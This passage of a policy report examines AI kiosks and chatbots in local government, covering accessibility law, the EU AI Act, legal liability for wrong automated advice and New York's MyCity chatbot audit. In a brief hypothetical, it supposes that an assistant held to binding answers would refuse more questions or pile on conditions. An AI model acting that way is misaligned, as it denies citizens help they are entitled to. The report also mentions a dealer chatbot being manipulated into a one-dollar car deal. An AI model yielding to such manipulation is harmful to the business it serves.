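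Gangnam, a district of Seoul, keeps the clerk in the conversation instead. *Lost in translation no more* (Jhoo, 2026) describes transparent screens at two of the district's service counters that show live subtitles in 130 languages for foreign and deaf visitors. If a subtitle makes no sense, the visitor can tell the clerk, who can rephrase. Officials have not yet assessed how accurate the translations are.

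### What accessibility rules require

The European Accessibility Act has applied to new products and services since 28 June 2025. According to the European Union's *Accessibility requirements for services and products*, its requirements include several ways to enter and receive information, a consistent layout and enough time to complete a task. These matter more at a kiosk than on a phone because, as Disability World points out, a visitor can't attach her own screen reader to a public machine. If the kiosk reads out the answer but not the source beneath it, a blind visitor gets less of an explanation than a sighted one.

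The Act may not cover every town hall kiosk. Digital Accessibility Centre's *Self-service terminals* lists payment terminals and interactive information terminals among the machines covered, but in the context of transport and consumer banking. A kiosk that takes parking fees is more likely to be covered than one that only answers questions. Member states may also let service providers keep using older terminals until the end of their economically useful life, up to 20 years after they entered use, according to *EU* by the law firm Bird & Bird. In a country that allows this, a terminal installed in May 2025 could stay in use until May 2045.

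South Korea's rules cover public offices more clearly. Public institutions have had to provide accessible kiosks since January 2024, and the duty extended to most businesses in January 2026. KMA's *New Accessibility Mandate for Automated Kiosks* (2026) lists voice guidance, braille or raised buttons, and adjustable screens or heights among the required features. A separate law, the Digital Inclusion Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. Asia Business Daily's *Kiosks Must Consider Vulnerable Groups from Manufacturing Stage* reports that the Act also places duties on manufacturers and leasing companies, and introduces an assessment for public bodies to carry out before adopting new "intelligent information services". That assessment would be a good time to check whether people can follow an AI kiosk's spoken explanations.

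Under the decree for Korea's Digital Inclusion Act, an operator can comply by taking just one of several measures, such as assigning staff to help or providing live voice guidance, as the journalist 손 (2026) explains in *의무화해 놓고 예외 조항 수두룩…‘배리어프리 키오스크’ 보급 더딘 까닭*. The official map showed only 3,482 accessible kiosks in July 2026, while the country had 536,602 kiosks of all kinds in 2023. A disability rights group has asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the exemptions, arguing that they defeat the duty to provide equal access.

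The group has a strong point about independence, since a blind person who needs a clerk to read the screen has to share private information with the clerk. But many disabled people also want staff. In the survey that Korea JoongAng Daily reports, 78.7% of people with visual impairments said that staff support or a call bell would make kiosks more accessible, and 72.3% of blind respondents preferred human help to a kiosk. Yet 54.2% of respondents had no one to help them when they used a kiosk, and staff are a poor substitute for an accessible machine when they are unavailable.

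### The clerk as a check

A clerk can correct a wrong answer before the woman pays for the permit or goes home, but only if something prompts her to go to the desk. In Toshima, the remote operator takes over when the AI can't resolve a question, and the Hanoi robot passes on complex ones. These arrangements help when the system fails visibly, but they may not catch a fluent answer based on last year's fee. A button for human help under every answer would let her decide when to ask. She may not press it, though, because people in Kim and colleagues' experiment had fewer follow-up questions when a wrong answer came with an explanation.

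The check would be safer if it didn't depend on the visitor having doubts. If she hands in the slip with her application, a clerk who knows this year's fee can spot the old one in seconds. The clerk may be the best person to check a kiosk's explanation, since the visitor used the machine because she didn't know the rule. The clerk can also report the mistake to whoever maintains the documents, so that the next visitor gets the right fee.

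Eunpyeong, another district of Seoul, uses AI for a task that visitors can check themselves. People dictate objections to parking fines at the district office, with staff to guide them, and software turns their speech into text, according to Asia Business Daily's *Eunpyeong District Introduces Easy AI Voice Service for Parking Fine Objections*. They know what they meant to say, so they can correct the text without any explanation from the machine, provided they can read it or have someone read it to them.

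Checking slips takes staff time, which kiosks are supposed to save. Sirma counts fewer front-desk enquiries as a benefit, but enquiries would also fall if more people went home believing a wrong answer. At the traffic of the Tokyo robot trial and an assumed accuracy of 90%, three or four visitors a day would get an inaccurate answer. To look for those errors, a clerk who spent one minute on each of the 35 slips would need 35 minutes a day.

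## Can a citizen use an explanation to hold the government to account?

Suppose no clerk catches the mistake. Last year the invented town gave half-price permits only to residents over 75. This year everyone on housing allowance qualifies if the car is registered to their address, but the kiosk still searches the old page. In March it tells the 71-year-old woman, "You don't qualify because you are under 75" and names the council's parking page as its source. She pays the full £80. In October a neighbour tells her about the new rule. She wants the council to refund £40 and fix the machine.

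### Explaining a rule and answering for conduct

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article about the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office, a minister or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

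The kiosk's reason resembles the explaining part of accountability, but Bovens excludes information and instructions for the general public. The screen showed why a 71-year-old pays full price under a rule that no longer existed. It contained nothing about the council leaving an old page in the machine for months, which is what the council has to answer for.

The woman could have typed "Are you sure?" and received another fluent reply. But the assistant didn't choose its own documents, and nobody can discipline it. Only the council can answer for the kiosk, and only to someone it has to take seriously. For Bovens, accountability requires the possibility of consequences. Without it, an official is only giving or withholding information at will. Having to explain a failure in front of television cameras can be enough of a consequence, even without a fine, and ombudsmen often win redress without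 any power to order it.

Bovens also distinguishes accountability from transparency. Accountability requires open records because a forum needs information, but publishing records doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine them. The same applies to the sources and reasons a kiosk displays, which can serve as evidence once someone with the power to ask questions takes up the case.

### The right to know that it is a machine

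The EU's AI Act gives citizens a right to know from the start of a conversation that they are dealing with AI. Under Article 50, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 50 AI Act Transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, providers must design systems that interact directly with people to make this clear, unless it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* gives chatbots, AI agents and avatars as examples of such systems. A kiosk like Toshima's, where a remote human sometimes takes over from an avatar, could hardly rely on the exception for obvious cases.

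This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the AI Omnibus, an amendment the EU adopted in July 2026, left the date unchanged. The amendment gave extra time only for another Article 50 duty, marking AI-generated text, sound and images so that software can detect them. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are meant to help authorities apply the article. The Commission approved their content on 20 July but postponed formal adoption until every language version was ready.

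Anyone who thinks a provider has broken the rule can complain to a national supervisory authority, though each member state decides how far it will fine its own public bodies. The complaint would be about the failure to disclose the use of a machine, not about any mistake it made.

Some American states have similar rules. Since January 2026, Texas has required government agencies to tell people that they are dealing with AI, even when it is obvious. California's rule would be more useful at a kiosk. Since 2025, state agencies that use generative AI to communicate with people about services and benefits have had to disclose this and explain how to reach a human employee. The rule covers only state agencies, so a town hall would have to adopt the practice voluntarily.

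### The right to an explanation of a decision

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (European Commission, *Article 86*). The right applies only if a public body or company based the decision on a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits.

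It is unclear when people can start using this right. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social ministry, gives the date as 2 August 2026. The amendment doesn't change the date for Article 86, but its text (Council of the European Union, 2026) postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Section 1 contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so a local council could argue that it has no high-risk system until those rules apply. A citizen could reply that Annex III already lists the system.

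Older systems may have longer to comply. If an authority puts a high-risk system into use before the new date and doesn't significantly change its design, the Act's general deadline is 2 August 2030.

The research programme AlgoSoc expects Article 86 to have limited practical effect, partly because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a similar right. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

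In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what explanation people are owed for an automated decision (case C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Neither a formula alone nor a long technical description of every step would be enough. The court suggested telling people how much the outcome would have changed if their personal data had been different. A company that invokes trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

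This standard is hard for a language model to meet, because the reasons it writes may not reflect how it produced its answer. Rerunning the case with one fact changed would be closer to what the court suggested.

The UK changed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules permit more automated decisions, but people can still obtain information about a significant decision, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. In the United States, federal agencies must test "high-impact" AI before use and offer human review and appeals under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. AI counts as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with legal or other significant effects.

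The consumer organisation BEUC argues for such rights in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), because people can't challenge an unfair or mistaken decision if they don't know the reasons for it. But this doesn't help the woman at the kiosk, because nobody made a decision about her. She asked a question and received general information about a parking rule.

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is an exception because it can apply even when no decision is made. Central government departments must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts with the public directly. GOV.UK Chat therefore has a record even though it only gives information. The requirement is government policy rather than a statute, and it doesn't bind local councils. Even a good record wouldn't show which page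 a kiosk used for a particular answer.

### Advice that stops someone applying

The distinction between information and a decision is less clear when staff follow the machine's assessment. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself because a lender relied heavily on it. If a parking clerk routinely copied the kiosk's assessment into the file, a court might treat that assessment as an automated decision too.

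The woman is in a harder position because she never applied. The kiosk's answer had the same effect on her as a refusal, but she didn't get a letter giving reasons and explaining how to appeal. When an explanation persuades more people that they don't qualify, fewer of them will apply and receive a decision they could challenge.

Under US social security law, if an employee of the Social Security Administration gives someone incorrect, misleading or incomplete information about eligibility, and the person doesn't apply as a result, the agency can treat a later application as if it had arrived on the day of the mistake. The person needs evidence beyond their own word, preferably in writing. The rule covers information from officers and employees, so it may not cover a chatbot's answer. A legislature could add a sentence or two extending the rule to automated advice, and this would help people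 misled by a kiosk more than another right to an explanation would.

### Who pays when the advice is wrong?

The council's rule entitled the woman to the reduction, so a refund would only correct what she paid. If the kiosk wrongly tells someone "You qualify", that person has a weaker claim, because they are asking the council to honour a discount that its rules don't allow.

The leading American case, *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), concerned wrong advice from a human clerk. Charles Richmond, a former navy welder on a disability pension, asked a navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing it. The staff relied on an outdated document and gave him a limit based on a rule that Congress had already changed. He took extra work as a school bus driver, earned too much and lost six months of his pension, worth $3,993. The Supreme Court refused to order payment.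 Under the Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only as Congress has authorized, and an official's mistake can't change what Congress authorized. The court also feared that agencies would restrict the information they give if they had to pay for their employees' mistakes.

That ruling concerns federal money, but strict rules can protect cities too. New York's highest court held in 1988 that the city could revoke part of a building permit its officials had issued by mistake, and the developer eventually had to remove 12 storeys from a tower. A chatbot's answer is unlikely to give a citizen more protection than the permit gave the developer.

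English law is somewhat more favourable to citizens. A public body that makes a clear statement may create a "legitimate expectation", and a court can then stop it from unfairly going back on the statement. In a 1989 tax case, the High Court required the statement to be clear, unambiguous and free of relevant qualification, and expected taxpayers to have disclosed all the relevant facts. "You qualify for half price" sounds clear enough, but the council could point to the notice beside it warning that AI makes mistakes, or argue that the visitor never mentioned her daughter's address. The courts also generally won't hold a public body to a promise it had no power to make.

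Published guidance can create a legitimate expectation that the government will follow it, as the UK Supreme Court accepted in *Gaines-Cooper* (2011), a dispute over a tax booklet about who counted as resident in the country. The taxpayers still lost, because the booklet as a whole didn't clearly support their reading. A link to the full guidance could therefore work against a kiosk user in court. Reading the guidance helps her, but if she relies only on an explanation that leaves out an exception, the council can argue that the exception was in the linked guidance.

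In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected an argument of that kind when the defendant was a company. Jake Moffatt had to fly to a grandmother's funeral and asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that passengers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the date on the ticket, but it linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out claims after travel. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. It also rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

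Moffatt, an airline passenger, won C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees. The claim requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. Moffatt used a screenshot of the chatbot's words as evidence of the statement. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but the case shows that an airline passenger may fare much better than a citizen with the same screenshot from a government website.

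### Simple answers to complicated law

*Automated Legal Guidance* (2020), by the American law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, describes a deeper problem. They studied tools such as the Interactive Tax Assistant of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which asks fixed questions and gives an answer. Tax law is full of exceptions and disputed points, but the public wants a short answer in plain words. Officials therefore present the law as simpler than it is, which Blank and Osofsky call "simplexity". For example, officials may state a disputed rule as settled, add the agency's own interpretation or leave out an exception.

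Leaflets do this too, but an automated tool makes the result look personal. A leaflet describes what most people can deduct, whereas a tool uses details of the user's circumstances to show what she can deduct. She has more reason to think the result takes account of her case, and so less reason to look for an exception. In the tax group's tests of GOV.UK Chat, the answer about giving a house to a sister carried the same risk.

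A taxpayer who relies on a wrong answer from the tool still owes whatever the law requires, and may owe a penalty as well. Federal law cancels penalties caused by wrong written advice from the IRS, but only when an officer or employee gave it in reply to a specific written request. An automated answer doesn't easily fit that description. Blank and Osofsky see this as unfair to people without money. Someone who pays for an accountant's opinion can often use it as a defence against penalties, while someone who relied on the government's free tool may have no such protection.

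They do not conclude that agencies should abolish these tools, and there is a strong case for keeping them. Few people can read a tax statute, telephone lines are often busy, and most questions are routine. People with ordinary questions are usually better off with a simplified answer than with no answer or a neighbour's guess. Simplification helps them when the result is right, but they bear all the consequences when it is wrong, although the agency chose what to leave out and is much better placed to know how often that misleads people.

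### MyCity, from launch to shutdown

New York City's MyCity chatbot shows how accountability can work without much help from explanations. The city launched the bot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions, using Microsoft's AI service and information from more than 2,000 city web pages. On 29 March 2024, the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY reported that it was advising people to break the law. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) says the bot had told users that employers could take workers' tips, shops could refuse cash and landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers.

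Offenhartz (2024) reported days later in *New York City's AI chatbot* that the city had left the bot online. Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix it. The bot's page now had a more prominent warning telling people to check answers through the links provided and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the bot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes.

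A few weeks earlier, the city's commissioner for small business had mentioned the Air Canada case on a panel. "That can't happen to government," he said, because government couldn't risk losing people's trust that way even once. The law on official mistakes makes his remark partly true in another sense, since a government is less likely than an airline to have to pay for a mistake.

The next serious scrutiny came from the NYC Comptroller, the city's elected auditor. The *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), published on 30 December, examined the whole MyCity portal, which had cost more than $100 million and included the chatbot as a small part. When the auditors asked about business waste, the bot replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. It handled a request for a summer camp for a "5 year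 old kid" but failed when the wording was "kid 5 year old". Even writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the result. The auditors noted that this could particularly disadvantage people with learning disabilities or limited English.

The agency responsible, the Office of Technology and Innovation, replied that the bot was more than 95% accurate. According to the auditors, the agency had divided the number of accurate answers by the number of questions recorded in a certain way, not by the number asked. When the auditors divided by the number asked, they got weekly rates of 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. The agency had also left out answers that it classed as having "Room for Improvement".

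The auditors and the agency also disagreed about complaints. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions, but only 70 rated an answer with a thumb up or down, and 50 of those ratings were negative. The auditors reported this as 71% dissatisfaction. The agency put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses, counting everyone who didn't press a button as content. Neither figure measures how often the answers were wrong, because people with a bad answer may be more likely to press the button, and those who believed a wrong answer had no reason to complain.

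The agency disagreed with all seven of the audit's recommendations, including one for structured testing of the chatbot. It said it already did such testing, but gave the auditors only a one-page summary of a test from 2023. According to the NYC Comptroller's overview of the audit (2025), the agency "chose not to implement any changes".

The consequence came from elsewhere, as Bovens says it often does after an audit. Zohran Mamdani became mayor of New York in January 2026 with a budget gap to close. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), a member of his transition team had seen the news reports and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down, and its page sent visitors to the city's main website.

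The shutdown came 22 months after the first reports. In that time, journalists, auditors and a new mayor filled the roles that Bovens assigns to a forum. They could check the bot's answers against the law, so they didn't need its account of its reasoning. Their work ended the service, but the shutdown did not repay any worker whose employer had taken their tips on the bot's advice.

### One wrong answer, one complaint

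The woman with the £80 permit starts at the front desk. A sympathetic clerk asks the kiosk her question, and it now gives the right answer because someone replaced the old page in June. The clerk then opens the parking page that the kiosk cited in March, and it also has the right rule. The council's files contain no application for a reduction, so as far as the clerk can see, she bought a full-price permit and has now changed her mind.

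If a web page changes after a kiosk has used it to answer a citizen's question, the link in the answer leads to the new version, which can then be used as evidence against her. Asking the question again doesn't help either, because the model might answer differently even if the page had stayed the same. When The Markup put a tenant lawyer's question to New York City's MyCity chatbot twice, in exactly the same words, both answers were very different from the one the lawyer had received.

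To make her case, she needs several things, and the council or its supplier holds nearly all of them:

| What she needs | Who has it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| The words of her question and the answer | The council or supplier, if the kiosk stores conversations | That it told her she didn't qualify, and on what facts |
| The version of the page that it used | The council's web team, if it keeps old versions | That the rule was out of date in March |
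| The system instructions on that day | The council or supplier | Whether an instruction shaped the answer |
| Test results and earlier complaints | The council or supplier | Whether staff knew about the problem or should have |
| The name of the office responsible | The council | Who has to reply |
| A route to a person | The kiosk's screen and the front desk | Where to take the complaint |

The on-screen explanation gave her a little of this. She remembers that the explanation included "under 75", a detail she is unlikely to have invented, and a web editor would recognise it as last year's rule. A good explanation can help even when it is wrong, because it identifies the rule that the assistant applied. "You don't qualify" would have left her with nothing to trace. A date beside the page title or a printed slip would have helped more.

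She can also use data protection law. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, which the UK has kept in its own version, people can ask for a copy of their personal data. A stored conversation can count as personal data if the council can link it to her. At a kiosk without a login, the council may reply that it can't tell which conversation was hers. She can help the council look for it with her receipt, which shows when she bought the permit at the desk, ten minutes after the conversation. In the UK, she can also request the instructions and test results under the Freedom of Information Act. The council normally has 20 working days to respond, and it may withhold some material to protect the supplier's commercial interests.

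If the log survives, her complaint is easy because the log shows her question, the answer and the old page, and the council refunds £40. If the council deleted the log after 30 days, she has only her memory and the phrase "under 75". If the council refuses a refund and the town is in England, she can go to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman. The ombudsman can investigate whether the council was at fault and recommend a refund, but it can't force the council to pay. It usually expects people to complain within 12 months of learning about the problem.

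She also wanted the council to fix the machine. The page is already correct, but other visitors probably received the same wrong answer between January and June. Most of them don't know it was wrong, so they won't complain. Only the council could find out how many people received it.

### Keeping the conversation

The simplest reform is to store each conversation with the identifiers of the pages, instructions and model version that produced it. Storage costs almost nothing. The Tokyo robot trial had 35 conversations a day. At that rate, a kiosk open 250 days a year would produce 8,750 records, or 175 megabytes if each took up 20 kilobytes. Many phones use more than that for an hour of video. Keeping old versions of web pages takes more organisation, but many councils already have software that does it.

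Privacy is a more serious objection. A visitor may mention her income, an illness or a violent partner, and a store of such conversations could leak, or other departments might want to search it. The kiosk could file the conversation under a random code instead of her name, and give her the code to quote in a complaint. Without the code, staff would find it hard to connect the text to her. Details she mentions, such as "I live at 14 Mill Lane", could still identify her, so the council would have to remove them where it could, limit access to the records and delete them on a fixed date.

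Records should be deleted only after the deadline for complaints has passed. When people have 12 months from discovering a problem to complain, deleting records after 30 days mostly protects the council. A person in danger should still be able to delete her conversation immediately, even though this destroys her evidence.

### Publishing the mistakes

A public error log would help people who don't know they received a wrong answer. An entry might read: "From 1 January to 12 June, the town hall kiosk gave last year's rule on parking reductions. About 60 people asked about it. If you paid full price and receive housing allowance, contact the parking office." The council can't write to anonymous visitors, but it can put the notice on the kiosk's opening screen and in the local newspaper.

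Officials have reasons to resist publishing an error log. Each entry could become a headline, and a council that looks hard for errors will publish more of them than one that doesn't. Staff might also start to classify mistakes as something milder, as New York's "Room for Improvement" category suggests, so someone outside the department that runs the kiosk should define what counts as an error. The log should also include the number of answers that staff checked, so that readers can tell a careful council from a negligent one.

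### Letting outsiders test it

Independent audits address the problem of operators assessing their own work. Auditors should ask each question several times and in different wordings, because New York's auditors found that repeating or rewording a question could change the answer. They should also check the sources behind the answers. Einarsson and colleagues point out that public AI services usually log questions and answers but seldom record whether the cited sources would hold up under expert review.

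One review of an assistant took five experts about eight weeks, which is more than a small town could pay for each year. Councils that buy the same assistant could share the cost of testing the model and its search. Staff from a neighbouring council could then check each council's own rules.

Limited access also makes it hard to test these assistants independently. In Route Fifty's *I tested 3 city AI chatbots. Here's what they actually do*, the researcher Katryna Peart describes trying several American cities' assistants as a resident would. Two required an app or a phone, so she couldn't test them independently, and another was offline. When she asked Denver's assistant what the city was doing about homelessness, it asked for the address of the issue. She criticises cities for giving residents no way to challenge what these systems tell them. Anyone can walk in and use a kiosk, but nobody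 can ask it 1,000 questions by hand while others wait. A council could offer researchers and journalists an online copy of the assistant with the same documents and instructions.

An audit has force only if someone must respond to it. New York's agency could reject every recommendation and continue as before. Requiring the agency to publish its reasons for any rejection and defend them before elected councillors would cost little and would provide the questioning that Bovens considers essential.

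### Making the answer binding

The most ambitious proposal is for the government to stand by what its assistant tells people. Tax authorities already do this for some of their own advice. In the United States, a taxpayer can describe a planned transaction in writing and obtain a ruling that the IRS will normally honour if the description was complete and accurate. But specialists write these rulings, and the standard fee is tens of thousands of dollars.

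Binding answers would be cheap for parking permits. If 10% of the kiosk's 8,750 yearly answers are inaccurate, and one in ten of those wrongly promises a £40 reduction, the council would honour about 88 false promises at a cost of £3,500 a year. These proportions are guesses, but the cost would have to be many times higher to exceed a clerk's salary. But a single wrong answer to the woman who gives her sister a flat could cost the public more than £20,000 in lost tax.

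Some people would also try to trick the assistant into promising too much. In 2023, a man persuaded a California car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a new car for one dollar. A rule that made the assistant's promises binding would have to exclude visitors who manipulated it or gave it wrong information about their circumstances, so a dispute would again depend on the stored conversation.

Officials might become more cautious, as the Supreme Court feared in *Richmond*. If every answer could cost money, an assistant would probably refuse more questions or add more conditions to its answers, and citizens would get less help. The court was thinking of employees, though, and a council can set different rules for different questions. It could stand by answers about its own fees and opening hours, and send people with complicated cases to the desk.

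A more modest step would be to waive penalties for people who relied honestly on a wrong answer. They would still pay the correct fee or tax, but no fine or interest. In 2022 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises on procedure, recommended that agencies consider whether good-faith reliance on automated guidance should be a defence against penalties, and tell users what they decide. Waiving penalties costs the public far less than honouring the wrong answer, and it doesn't require officials to give anyone a benefit that the law denies. A council could print its policy on the kiosk: "If this answer is wrong and you told us the facts correctly, you will not pay a penalty."
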